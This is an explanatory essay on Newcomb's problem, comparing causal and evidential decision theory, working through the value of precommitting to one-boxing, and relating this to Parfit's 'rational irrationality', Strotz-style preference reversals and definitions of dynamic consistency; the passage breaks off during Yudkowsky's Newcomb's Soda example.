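# Precommitment in Newcomb's problem and the definition of dynamic consistency

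## Newcomb's problem and two ways of supposing a choice

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure of the outcomes. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent must choose between taking one box and taking two, after a very accurate predictor has predicted her choice and filled the boxes accordingly. Philosophers mostly use the problem to compare causal decision theory (CDT) with evidential decision theory (EDT), which imply opposite choices. A person who would take both boxes on the day might also want, a week earlier, to make herself someone who takes one. Decision theorists disagree about whether this makes her dynamically inconsistent, meaning in conflict with herself over time.

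In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and she keeps the contents of whatever she takes. Some time before she chooses, a predictor examines her. It puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects her to one-box and leaves the box empty if it expects her to two-box. The predictor is right 99% of the time, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. The agent knows everything about the arrangement except what the predictor predicted.

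| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) lists further conditions that the puzzle needs. Causes do not run backwards in time. The agent plays once, so she has no reputation to protect, and she values money in proportion to its amount. She has ample time to think after the predictor has stocked the boxes, and she is free to change her mind. She also knows nothing about herself that would make the 99% figure wrong in her case. Neal shows why this last condition matters with the example of a philosophy graduate student. The predictor asked her only whether she was one, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. She can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Her choice is no longer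 evidence of what is in the box, and supporters of both theories would tell her to take both boxes.

Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, and that on some views of consciousness the simulated agent would be conscious too. If so, the agent could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation, and because the simulation's choice causes the prediction, CDT would favour one-boxing. The standard problem excludes this possibility because the agent is sure that she is the person in front of the boxes and that the predictor worked from some reading of her character, such as the brain scan taken the night before in Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*.

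### The case for each choice

The argument for two-boxing starts from the fact that the million is already in the opaque box or it isn't. If it is, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing therefore dominates one-boxing, meaning that it does better in every possible state of the world. Schwarz illustrates this with an imaginary friend who helped prepare the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice would pay more. The friend would signal "take both" whether the opaque box was full or empty. The agent knows this in advance, so she can follow the advice without having such a friend.

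The argument for one-boxing is a calculation of expected value, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by how probable each one is. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) works it out for a predictor with 99% accuracy:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Nozick posed the problem to friends and students. Almost all of them found the answer obvious, but they split about evenly on which answer was right.

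Dominance reasoning is reliable only where the states are independent of the acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so she had better not study. She mistakenly treats passing and failing as fixed, when studying affects which of them happens. The dispute over Newcomb's problem is about which kind of independence dominance reasoning requires. The contents of the opaque box are causally independent of the agent's choice, because nothing she does now will change them, but not probabilistically independent of it, because her choice is excellent evidence of what the predictor did. People who require only causal independence can therefore use the dominance argument, while those who require probabilistic independence have to rely on the expected-utility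 calculation.

One-boxers often add that people like them end up rich. Schwarz gives the two-boxers' reply that people who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket won't make anyone rich. On this view, the successful one-boxers were lucky to be offered a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and they took the smaller sum.

### Conditioning on an act and intervening on it

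Under each theory, the agent should maximise expected utility, where utility is a number measuring how much she values an outcome. The theories differ in how she should suppose that she performs an act when calculating its expected utility. A stands for the act, a for a particular option, U for utility and s for a state of the world, such as the opaque box being full.

EDT: choose the a that maximises E[U | A = a] = Σ P(s | A = a) × U(a, s)

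CDT: choose the a that maximises E[U | do(A = a)] = Σ P(s | do(A = a)) × U(a, s)

The sums run over all the states. In the EDT formula, the agent conditions on her act, meaning that she treats it as news and updates on it. In the CDT formula, she intervenes by supposing that A takes the value a while everything that A does not cause stays as it was. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* describes this as picturing the world exactly as it is up to the moment of the act, changing only the act, and then letting time run forward.

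The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* illustrates the difference with Cheryl, who sometimes has a potassium deficiency that she cannot feel. The deficiency tends to make her eat a banana and to give her a migraine, but the banana does not cause the migraine. She has the deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she has a 90% chance of eating a banana and a 90% chance of a migraine, and on other days each chance is 10%. For her, a banana has a utility of 1 and a migraine has a utility of −20.

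Suppose a colleague hears that Cheryl ate a banana this morning. The news raises the probability that she has the deficiency from 20% to about 69%, and with it the probability of a migraine from 26% to about 65%. Hearing that she had skipped the banana would have lowered the probability of a migraine to about 12%. When Cheryl conditions on her own acts in this way, eating the banana has an expected utility of about −12 and skipping it about −2.4, so under the simplest form of EDT she skips it.

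Suppose instead that the colleague makes Cheryl eat a banana, whatever her potassium level. That banana reveals nothing about her potassium, so the probability of a migraine stays at 26%. In a causal graph, a diagram with arrows running from causes to their effects, an intervention on a variable deletes the arrows that point into it and leaves the others alone. Here it deletes the arrow from potassium to banana. If Cheryl treats her own choice as an intervention, eating the banana has an expected utility of −4.2 and skipping it −5.2. Eating it adds one unit of pleasure without changing the probability of a migraine, so under CDT she eats it. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), traced much of the disagreement between the two theories to the distinction between conditioning on a choice and intervening on it.

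It is fair to ask whether a choice really is an intervention. Schwarz's *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent's character fully determines what she does, and the predictor errs only because it reads that character imperfectly. Nothing else in the model could then set her choice, so an intervention in the technical sense isn't available to her, though she still has a decision to make. His remedy is to return to an older formula, due to David Lewis and Brian Skyrms. The agent lists the ways things might stand that are outside her influence (K), works out how good each act would be in each of them, and weights the results by how probable she finds each K before she acts:

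EU(a) = Σ P(K) × U(K and a)

Newcomb's problem needs only two such hypotheses, that the box is full and that it is empty, and they give the same results as the do-formula. Other founders of CDT used the probabilities of counterfactuals of the form "if I were to do a, then s would be the case". Gallow shows in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that these formulations all assign the same values under suitable assumptions. So we can use do(A = a) as shorthand for holding fixed whatever the act does not influence, and CDT does not need the agent's choice to come from outside the causal order.

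The *Causal Models* entry links the philosopher Huw Price to a different worry, that the contrast might vanish. If Cheryl is certain that her choice is an intervention, she will no longer think that her potassium has any bearing on whether she eats the banana. Eating it then gives her no evidence about migraines, so EDT agrees with CDT. Even if this is right about the banana case, the conditions of Newcomb's problem rule it out, because the agent accepts that the predictor is 99% accurate about the choice she is now making.

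### What the boxes are worth under each theory

Let q be the agent's probability, as she stands in front of the boxes, that the million is there. An intervention on her choice leaves the contents of the box alone, so she uses the same q for both options:

E[U | do(one-box)] = 1,000,000q + 0 × (1 − q) = 1,000,000q

E[U | do(two-box)] = 1,001,000q + 1,000 × (1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever q is, so an agent who follows CDT can choose without knowing how likely the million is, although q greatly affects how much she expects to win. Her estimate of q depends on what she expects to do. If p is her probability that she will one-box, then q = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p). When comparing the options, EDT replaces q with the probability of the million conditional on each act, which is 99% for one-boxing and 1% for two-boxing.

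| What the agent expects to do | q | CDT: one box | CDT: both boxes | EDT: one box | EDT: both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly two-box | about 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Could go either way | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Almost certainly one-box | about 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

In the top row, an agent who is nearly sure that she will two-box values two-boxing at about $11,000 under either theory. The theories differ on the value of one-boxing, which she does not expect to do. Under CDT it is worth about $10,000, because the box is probably empty and taking it alone wouldn't fill it. Under EDT it is worth $990,000, because learning that she was going to one-box would lead her to conclude that the box was probably full.

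The conflict arises even when the predictor is much less than 99% accurate. Under EDT, if the accuracy is R, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000R and two-boxing is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R), so Neal calculates that one-boxing is worth more whenever R exceeds 0.5005. He concludes that a real predictor could set up the problem by sorting people into categories and using ordinary statistical differences between them. Nozick thought that everyone would take both boxes if the accuracy were only 60%, but Neal doubts this. Some philosophers hold that a perfectly reliable predictor would make one-boxing plainly right, since the choice would then be between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The *Causal Decision Theory* entry sides with Howard Sobel in rejecting this view, because even an agent who was certain to find the million would have done $1,000 better by taking both boxes.

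### The order of events

So far, the agent has made her choice after the predictor set up the boxes. To ask what she would have wanted earlier, it helps to distinguish three points in time.

- At t0 the predictor has not yet examined her. She can still do things that affect what it will find, such as training herself in a habit or making a binding arrangement.
- At t1 the predictor reads her disposition, the standing state of the agent that later produces her choice, and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty.
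- At t2 she takes one box or both.

Neal points out that if the agent deliberates before the predictor commits itself, her thinking could influence the prediction, in which case CDT and EDT need not conflict. His version therefore gives her time to deliberate between t1 and t2.

In the causal graph, an arrow runs from the agent's act at t0 to her disposition, and arrows run from the disposition to both the prediction and the choice at t2. The prediction determines what is in the opaque box, and the box's contents and her choice determine what she is paid. No arrow runs from the choice to the prediction, which came first. This is Cheryl's graph with the disposition in place of the potassium deficiency, the choice in place of the banana and the prediction in place of the migraine. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, draws a similar diagram, with an arrow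 from the agent's decision theory to the prediction. He imagines a predictor that can pick up traces of how a person reasons, perhaps from eye movements or neural activity.

Intervening on the choice at t2 deletes the arrow from disposition to choice and leaves the prediction unchanged. Intervening on the act at t0 can change the prediction, because the prediction is downstream of the act and every arrow between them stays in place. The same formula therefore gives the agent no influence over the million at t2 but can give her a good deal of it at t0. At t2, a causal decision theorist takes both boxes, however likely she thinks it is that the million is there. What would she choose at t0, if she could then change the disposition that the predictor is about to read?

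## Why a causal decision theorist would pay to become a one-boxer

Suppose that at t0 someone offers the agent a drug that will make her take only the opaque box at t2, whatever she thinks by then. If she follows CDT, she will be willing to pay almost a million dollars for it.

### What binding is worth

The drug would give her a one-boxing disposition. At t1 the predictor would examine her, and with 99% probability it would recognise the disposition and put the million in the opaque box. At t2 she would take only that box.

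E[U | do(bind)] = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

If she declines, she will still be free to choose at t2, so she has to predict her own choice. She knows she will still follow CDT, so she expects to take both boxes and expects the predictor to foresee this.

E[U | do(stay free)] = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The difference, $979,000, is the most she would pay for the drug. The drug raises the probability of the million from 1% to 99%, which is worth $980,000 to her, but she gives up the $1,000 in the transparent box.

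EDT assigns the same two figures to one-boxing and two-boxing at t2, but the causal decision theorist calculates them at t0 from the drug's effects. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that even causal decision theorists agree that people should precommit to one-boxing if they can do so before the predictor examines them. He adds that an AI with access to its own source code could easily precommit. If such an AI followed CDT and considered in advance that it might face the problem, it would rewrite itself to take one box.

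The agent binds herself because she will be examined, not because she distrusts her later self. At t2 she will value money and reason as she does now. If nobody were going to examine her, the drug would only lose her $1,000.

### When the binding might not reach the predictor

The drug might work too slowly to show up at t1, or the predictor might rely on an old brain scan. Let r be the probability that the predictor reads the new disposition. With probability 1 − r, it reads her old two-boxing disposition, and the opaque box then has only a 1% chance of holding the million. She takes one box in either case, because the drug has worked by t2.

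E[U | do(bind)] = 990,000r + 10,000(1 − r) = 10,000 + 980,000r

Staying free is still worth $11,000, so binding is worth more when 980,000r exceeds 1,000, which happens when the probability r is above about 0.1%.

| Chance that the binding reaches the predictor (r) | Value of binding | Gain over staying free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | −$1,000 |
| 1% | $19,800 | $8,800 |
| 10% | $108,000 | $97,000 |
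| 50% | $500,000 | $489,000 |
| 100% | $990,000 | $979,000 |

The predictor's accuracy is a different quantity from r. If a 99% accurate predictor has already filled the boxes, or made its prediction before the agent was born, r is zero and she would pay up to $1,000 to avoid the drug.

The smoking lesion problem has the same payoffs with r fixed at zero. Smoking is stipulated to be harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also causes fatal lung cancer in 99% of those who have it. People without the lesion have a 1% chance of the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, point out that a causal decision theorist would eagerly bind herself to one-box in Newcomb's problem but would refuse to bind herself not to smoke. Binding herself not to smoke would cost her $1,000 without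 changing her chance of cancer, because it can't affect whether she has the lesion.

### Wanting the disposition without endorsing the act

The agent's expected winnings depend on the disposition that the predictor examines at t1 and on what she does at t2. Her act normally matches her disposition, but we can calculate the value of each combination.

| | She takes one box | She takes both boxes |
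|---|---|---|
| The predictor examines a one-boxing disposition | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| The predictor examines a two-boxing disposition | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Having the one-boxing disposition at t1 is worth $980,000 to her whatever she later does, but taking only one box at t2 costs her $1,000, regardless of which disposition the predictor examined. She can therefore want the disposition without wanting to perform the act. Ideally, she would pass for a one-boxer and then take both boxes, for an expected $991,000. The drug cannot give her this, because the disposition that the predictor examines also produces her choice, so she settles for an expected $990,000.

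By CDT's standard, two-boxing is the rational act in both rows of the table. At t0 the agent can therefore believe, without contradicting herself, that she would do well to become a one-boxer and that one-boxing would be irrational when the time came.

James Joyce makes this point in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), in a passage that Yudkowsky's post reproduces. A psychologist has put $1,000,000 in the bank accounts of people who he predicts will refuse an extra $1,000. Irene, who refuses the $1,000, is rich, and Rachel, who takes it, is not. Rachel admits to Irene that she wishes she were the refusing type, but in Joyce's words, she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". Irene could choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while Rachel could choose only between nothing and $1,000. Yudkowsky objects that Rachel envies only Irene's choice, since the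 predictor rewards anyone it expects to one-box, however they reason, and Rachel could have made the same choice.

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Ian Wells completely separates the reward from the choice with a game called Bluecomb, in which an observer fills the opaque box for people who seem to have blue eyes. Blue-eyed Blue always takes one box and green-eyed Green always takes both. Blue gets much richer, although he gives up $1,000 every time he plays. Green could sensibly pay a great deal for convincing blue contact lenses before the observer looked at him, and he would then take both boxes. He could want the lenses without thinking that Blue chooses well. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can't acquire the feature that the predictor rewards without also taking only one box, so it is easier to confuse wanting the feature with wanting to one-box.

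Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who published an early formulation of CDT in 1978, accepted that two-boxers end up poorer. They concluded that if a good predictor richly rewards the irrationality it predicts, irrational people will get rich. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, agreed, but preferred to call the irrationality "pre-rewarded", since the money is in place before the irrational act and is not caused by it. He argued that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million to take when they chose.

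This is true of an agent who first hears of the game at t2. An agent who is offered the drug at t0 does have a choice about the million, and it is the kind of causal choice Lewis thought mattered. His view of the act at t2 is compatible with her paying for the drug. He also admitted that one-boxers could consistently reject the charge of irrationality. Under EDT, an act is the rational one if the agent expects that only that act has been richly pre-rewarded.

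### Parfit on making oneself irrational

Derek Parfit argued that any plausible theory of rational choice will sometimes recommend becoming someone who will choose irrationally, though this may sound paradoxical. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines that a robber breaks into his house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens the safe where he keeps his gold. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If Parfit hands over the gold, the robber may kill the whole family to stop them from describing his car. If he refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious.

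Parfit imagines that a robber is threatening him and that he drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He then tells the robber that he loves his children and so would like them killed. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. Parfit calls the case "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery" because he got the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict*. He argues that it was rational to take the drug but that what he does under its influence is still irrational, a combination he calls "rational irrationality". He uses the case as a counterexample to the principle that it cannot be irrational to act on a motive if it was rational to acquire the motive and would be irrational to lose it.

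The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, holding that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is in the agent's interests. On his view the drugged acts were rational. They were also useful, because they convinced the robber that threats were pointless. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, answered by changing the story so that the robber watches Parfit take the drug and knows what it does. The crazy behaviour then has no further use, but Parfit still burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier's view implies that even this is rational, which Parfit finds hard to believe.

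The revised story closely matches Newcomb's problem. Once the predictor has read the agent's disposition at t1, the agent gains nothing by actually leaving the $1,000 behind at t2.

Parfit's other main example concerns two people on a desert island, neither of whom can deceive the other. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, and he uses this to enslave the other. The slave makes himself into someone who ignores all threats, which frees him, because threatening him is now pointless. Then the man with the bomb forgets about the change and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If the former slave ignores this threat, both will die. Parfit thinks it was rational to acquire the disposition and would be irrational to act on it now.

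Gauthier at first accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational. He later added the requirement that the man still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Parfit replied that the disposition might already have saved the man's life once, in which case it would still be rational under the revised rule for him to ignore the threat and die over a coconut. Parfit also considered a stricter rule that Gauthier could adopt, under which acting on a disposition is rational only if having it is making one's life go better at the time.

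The two rules differ on whether an agent who took the drug in Newcomb's problem is rational to one-box. Acquiring the one-boxing disposition raised her expected winnings by $979,000, so on Gauthier's revised rule she is rational to act on it. On the stricter rule she isn't, because by t2 the disposition can bring her no further benefit and will cost her $1,000. A causal decision theorist can agree with Gauthier about which dispositions to acquire and with Parfit about the acts that follow. Parfit's examples undercut the inference from "it was worth paying to become a one-boxer" to "one-boxing is rational", but they do not prove that one-boxing is irrational, since a one-boxer has other arguments for it.

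Parfit also distinguishes an irrational act from an irrational person. His character Kate is a writer whose strongest desire is to make her books as good as possible, and she often works until she is exhausted and depressed. She believes that her interests depend only on her own happiness, so she regards the overwork as irrational. Yet she would be less happy overall if she cared less about her books, because her work would bore her. She concludes that some of her acts are irrational but worth accepting, and that she herself is not irrational. An agent who has made herself a one-boxer could regard leaving the $1,000 behind in the same way.

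### Extra options and strength of will

Whether the agent could save the cost of the drug by firmly deciding at t0 to take one box depends on what it means to be able to bind oneself. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) distinguishes two senses of this ability. In the first, the agent has extra acts available. If we draw her future choices as a branching tree, a binding act takes her straight to the outcome she would have reached by following a particular course of action. In the second, she has the same acts available as anyone else, but also the willpower to carry out whatever she plans.

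Meacham argues that only the extra acts help someone who always follows a standard decision theory. If she plans to do what her theory recommends at each stage, willpower makes no difference because she would have done so anyway. If she plans to do something her theory forbids, she can't carry out the plan without violating the theory. In Newcomb's problem, a perfect causal decision theorist who plans to two-box expects $11,000, with or without an iron will. If she plans to one-box, she has to abandon either the plan or CDT at t2. Taking the drug avoids this problem because it is a single act at t0, and CDT recommends it at that time.

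Suppose she makes the resolution anyway. When she reconsiders between t1 and t2, taking both boxes will still be worth $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. She would take both even if her resolution had fooled the predictor and she were nearly sure of finding the million. But the predictor bases its prediction on the disposition that will produce her choice, which includes her tendency to reconsider and follow CDT. It therefore predicts that she will two-box and leaves the opaque box empty.

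She may not even be able to form the resolution sincerely. Gauthier claimed that people who thought nuclear retaliation irrational could not intend to retaliate, even if the intention would be a useful deterrent. Parfit finds it implausible that we can never acquire a disposition to do what we believe irrational, since the drug in the robbery case gives him one. He allows that acquiring such a disposition may often be hard and may require an indirect method such as drugs or hypnosis. Persuading oneself that the act is rational is no easier, because it is hard to believe something just because the belief would be useful.

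An imperfect causal decision theorist has better prospects. Suppose she will act on her resolution at t2 without reopening the question with probability s, and the predictor can tell, with its usual accuracy, whether she will. The resolution is then worth 990,000s + 11,000(1 − s), or 11,000 + 979,000s. A 1% chance of sticking to it would be worth an extra $9,790, so she would have good reason to practise keeping her resolutions. Meacham mentions that we could also describe someone with an iron will as having an extra act available, that of deciding once and for all. If she has that ability, her decision at t0 has the same effect as the drug.

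She could also change what she will have to gain at t2. Suppose that at t0 she signs an enforceable contract to pay a stranger $2,000 if she takes both boxes, and that the predictor takes the contract into account. With q as her probability at t2 that the million is there, the options are now worth:

E[U | do(one-box)] = 1,000,000q

E[U | do(two-box)] = 1,000,000q + 1,000 − 2,000 = 1,000,000q − 1,000

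One-boxing is now $1,000 better whatever q is, so she follows CDT and takes one box. The predictor can foresee this, so signing is worth as much to her as the drug, although she never expects to pay the $2,000. Any penalty above $1,000 would be enough. She would also take one box without a penalty if she would give up more than $1,000 to avoid breaking her own resolution. In these cases she can reconsider as often as she likes before t2 and never has to do anything she considers irrational.

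## What dynamic consistency means in the theory of choice over time

People also bind themselves when no predictor is involved, for example by joining savings clubs that lock their money away until Christmas. The economist Robert Strotz gave an early formal account of this behaviour in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He imagined a consumer who plans how to spread a fixed stock of spending over time and can reconsider the plan later. He found that she generally would not keep to the plan, even if her desires and means turned out exactly as she had expected.

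The trouble comes from how she discounts later rewards. Suppose she values a reward at its dollar amount divided by one plus the number of days she has to wait. On Friday she will choose between $100 that day and $150 on Saturday.

| | $100 on Friday | $150 on Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Value to her on Monday | 100 ÷ 5 = $20 | 150 ÷ 6 = $25 |
| Value to her on Friday | 100 ÷ 1 = $100 | 150 ÷ 2 = $75 |

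On Monday she prefers to wait for the $150, and would pay up to $5 for a device that would force her to. On Friday she prefers the $100, although she has learned nothing about either reward since Monday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites experiments suggesting that humans and other animals often discount in a way that produces such reversals.

Strotz proved that a person is sure to keep to her plans only if she discounts at a constant rate, which he called the "harmony case". If each day of delay takes 10% off the value of a reward, Saturday's $150 is worth 1.35 times as much to her as Friday's $100, whether she compares them on Monday or on Friday. Someone who doesn't discount at a constant rate can precommit, or she can pick the best plan among those she will actually carry out. Strotz himself precommitted by taking his salary over twelve months instead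 of nine, though this meant giving up interest he could have used. He saw nothing irrational in the reversal of preference itself, provided that the person took it into account.

### Three ways to handle a reversal

In 1976, the economist Peter Hammond extended the analysis from consumption to decision trees, which have points where the agent chooses, points where chance determines what happens, and an outcome at the end of each branch. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* describes Hammond's example of a person who is considering an addictive drug. She first decides whether to take it. If she does, she later decides whether to stop or carry on. At the start, she most wants to take it for a while and then stop, and she would rather refuse it than become an addict. But she is certain that once she starts, she will be addicted and prefer to carry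 on.

The philosopher Edward McClennen distinguished three ways of choosing in such a tree. A myopic chooser does whatever looks best at each point and ignores how her preferences will change. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and rules out any plan she would abandon. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and sticks to it, even when she would choose differently if she had no plan.

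| Chooser | First choice | Second choice | Her original ranking of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Takes the drug, planning to stop | Carries on | Worst |
| Sophisticated | Refuses, because she predicts that she would carry on | Does not arise | Second best |
| Resolute | Takes the drug, resolving to stop | Stops | Best |

Only the myopic chooser abandons her plan. The sophisticated chooser avoids this by ruling out the plan she likes best, but her preference between stopping and carrying on would still reverse if she took the drug. Her behaviour is consistent over time although her preferences are not. The causal decision theorist who pays to become a one-boxer is also sophisticated in this sense, because she predicts that she would two-box if left free, and acts on that prediction. This leaves open whether her preferences also reverse.

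### Abandoning a plan without a change of taste

In the addict's case, the drug changes what she wants. Economists later found that a person with fixed tastes can also abandon her plans if she does not maximise expected utility. The best-known discussion is Mark Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). His argument is easiest to follow with a pair of choices that McClennen took from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500. Many also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400.

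Suppose someone with both preferences has a 34% chance of being offered the first choice and will otherwise get nothing. Planning to gamble gives her a 33% chance of $2,500 overall, while planning to take the certain money gives her a 34% chance of $2,400, so she plans to gamble. But if she gets the offer, she prefers the certain $2,400 and takes it.

She changes course because she ignores the 66% risk of getting nothing once it has passed. Machina called this way of choosing "consequentialism", and he thought that people who don't maximise expected utility could reasonably reject it. Lotito explains that Machina's agent keeps counting the risk she has already borne, so she still prefers the gamble when the offer comes. This is close to resolute choice, which McClennen (1990) presents in the chapter *Connections* as a solution for agents whose methods of evaluation conflict with expected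 utility theory. Hammond, by contrast, argued that acts should be valued only by their consequences, and that an agent who does this consistently in every decision tree must satisfy two central axioms of expected utility theory.

Someone who maximises expected utility cannot have this pair of preferences. If $2,400 has a higher utility than the gamble, then a 34% chance of $2,400 has a higher expected utility than a 34% chance of the gamble, with nothing otherwise in both cases. CDT and EDT both rank acts by an expected utility, and the agent in Newcomb's problem values money in the same way throughout, so neither impatience nor an attitude to risk can explain why she wants to bind herself.

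### The general schema and its gap

These cases suggest a general definition. An agent is dynamically consistent if she ranks the acts available at t2 in the same order at t0 as at t2, provided that she learns only what she expected to learn in between. If chance determines whether she gets to choose at t2, her ranking at t0 is for the case in which she does.

The condition about learning is needed because a person who plans a picnic and cancels it when it unexpectedly rains is not being inconsistent. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz assumes that no relevant information about the world arrives between the choices. In the discussion below his post, he welcomed a reader's suggestion to require that the agent learn nothing unexpected. Under that condition, she may still learn how she acted at an earlier stage, as she always knew she would.

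To rank the later acts at t0, the agent has to suppose that she will perform each of them. The definition does not specify whether she should do this by conditioning on the act or by intervening on it. In ordinary trees, she gets the same ranking either way.

To see why, let s stand for a state of the world that the later act A does not influence, and let U(a, s) be the utility of everything that would follow from doing a in that state. P₀ and E₀ are her probabilities and expectations at t0. Suppose that the act carries no news about these states, so that P₀(s | A = a) = P₀(s) for every option a. Then:

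E₀[U | A = a] = Σ P₀(s | A = a) × U(a, s)

= Σ P₀(s) × U(a, s)

= E₀[U | do(A = a)]

The second line follows from the assumption that the act provides no evidence about the state. The third follows because intervening on the act does not change the probability of any state. Each later act therefore has the same value whether we condition on it or intervene on it.

If her utilities stay the same and she learns nothing relevant before t2, her probabilities will also be the same at t2, so her ranking won't change. If she learns something she expected to learn, such as that chance has brought her to the choice, she updates on it, and the same argument works with the updated probabilities, provided that the act still gives no evidence about s. Siniscalchi (2011) states the general result that Bayesian updating, with unchanging risk preferences, ensures dynamic consistency.

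The impatient person's ranking reverses because her utilities change between Monday and Friday. The method of supposition makes no difference in her case, because her choice tells her nothing about which rewards are on offer. On Monday, waiting is worth $5 more to her whether she treats waiting as news or imagines making herself wait.

The assumption behind the second line fails in Newcomb's problem because the later choice is strong evidence of what will be in the opaque box. The earlier self's ranking of the two acts therefore depends on whether she conditions on the later choice or treats it as an intervention. We can't tell from the general definition whether causal decision theory is dynamically consistent without specifying which she should do.

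### The comparison with central banks

In online discussions, people with a background in macroeconomics have argued that Newcomb's problem is an ordinary problem of time consistency. They compare it to a problem that economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made famous in 1977. A central bank wants the public to expect low inflation. Once firms and workers have set prices and wages on that expectation, the bank can raise employment for a while by allowing more inflation than they expected. The public foresees this and expects high inflation from the start, so the bank ends up with high inflation and no extra jobs. It would do better if it could bind itself to keep inflation low.

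Roman Frydman, Gerald O'Driscoll and Andrew Schotter pointed out in 1982 that the bank's outcomes line up with those in Newcomb's problem.

| Rank | Newcomb's problem | The central bank |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Both boxes, with the million there | High inflation when the public expected low |
| Second | One box, with the million there | Low inflation when the public expected low |
| Third | Both boxes, with no million | High inflation when the public expected high |
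| Worst | One box, with no million | Low inflation when the public expected high |

On this view, the dispute over Newcomb's problem arises because people confuse two points in time. An agent who can commit before the prediction should commit to one-boxing, and an agent already in front of the boxes should two-box. Ordinary expected utility theory gives both answers, so nobody needs a new decision theory.

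This correctly describes what a causal decision theorist would do at t0 and at t2. But the same argument compares Newcomb's problem to wanting one's future self to eat half a cookie and then eating all of it, which is a different kind of conflict. The cookie eater's preference between half a cookie and a whole one reverses, as in Strotz's theory. The central bank, by contrast, can rank the four outcomes in the same order throughout. Both before and after the public forms its expectations, the bank would most like to surprise it, and the bank binds itself only in order to change those expectations.

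Economists call both cases "time inconsistency", because in both the best plan with commitment differs from what the agent will do without it. CDT is time-inconsistent in this broad sense. It doesn't follow that the causal decision theorist ranks one-boxing above two-boxing at t0 and below it at t2. At t0 she values binding herself, which has effects that the later choice lacks.

### Yudkowsky's definition

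Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, connects dynamic consistency more closely to precommitment. He agrees with McClennen that resolute choosers do better than sophisticated ones, who have to spend resources to bind themselves. He thinks it is better still to be an agent that doesn't need resolve because its way of deciding gives the same answer whenever the agent uses it. He calls such an agent's decisions dynamically consistent.

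Yudkowsky treats paying to precommit as a sign of inconsistency only in a "time-invariant" problem, where people who perform the same act at the same time get the same outcome regardless of when they decided on it. He argues that Newcomb's problem is time-invariant because the predictor foresees on-the-spot decisions as accurately as precommitted ones. One-boxers of both kinds get the million, so the causal decision theorist pays to precommit while others get the same million without paying.

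She could reply, he adds, that she precommits only to influence the predictor, and that deciding early affects it in a way that deciding late does not. On this account, "the preference reversal is illusory".

Yudkowsky answers that evidential decision theorists could make a similar excuse. In a case he calls Newcomb's Soda, experimenters give each person one of two sodas at random. The first soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the second creates an unconscious desire for vanilla. Everyone given the first soda receives $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Of the people who choose each flavour, 90% drank the soda that creates a desire for it.

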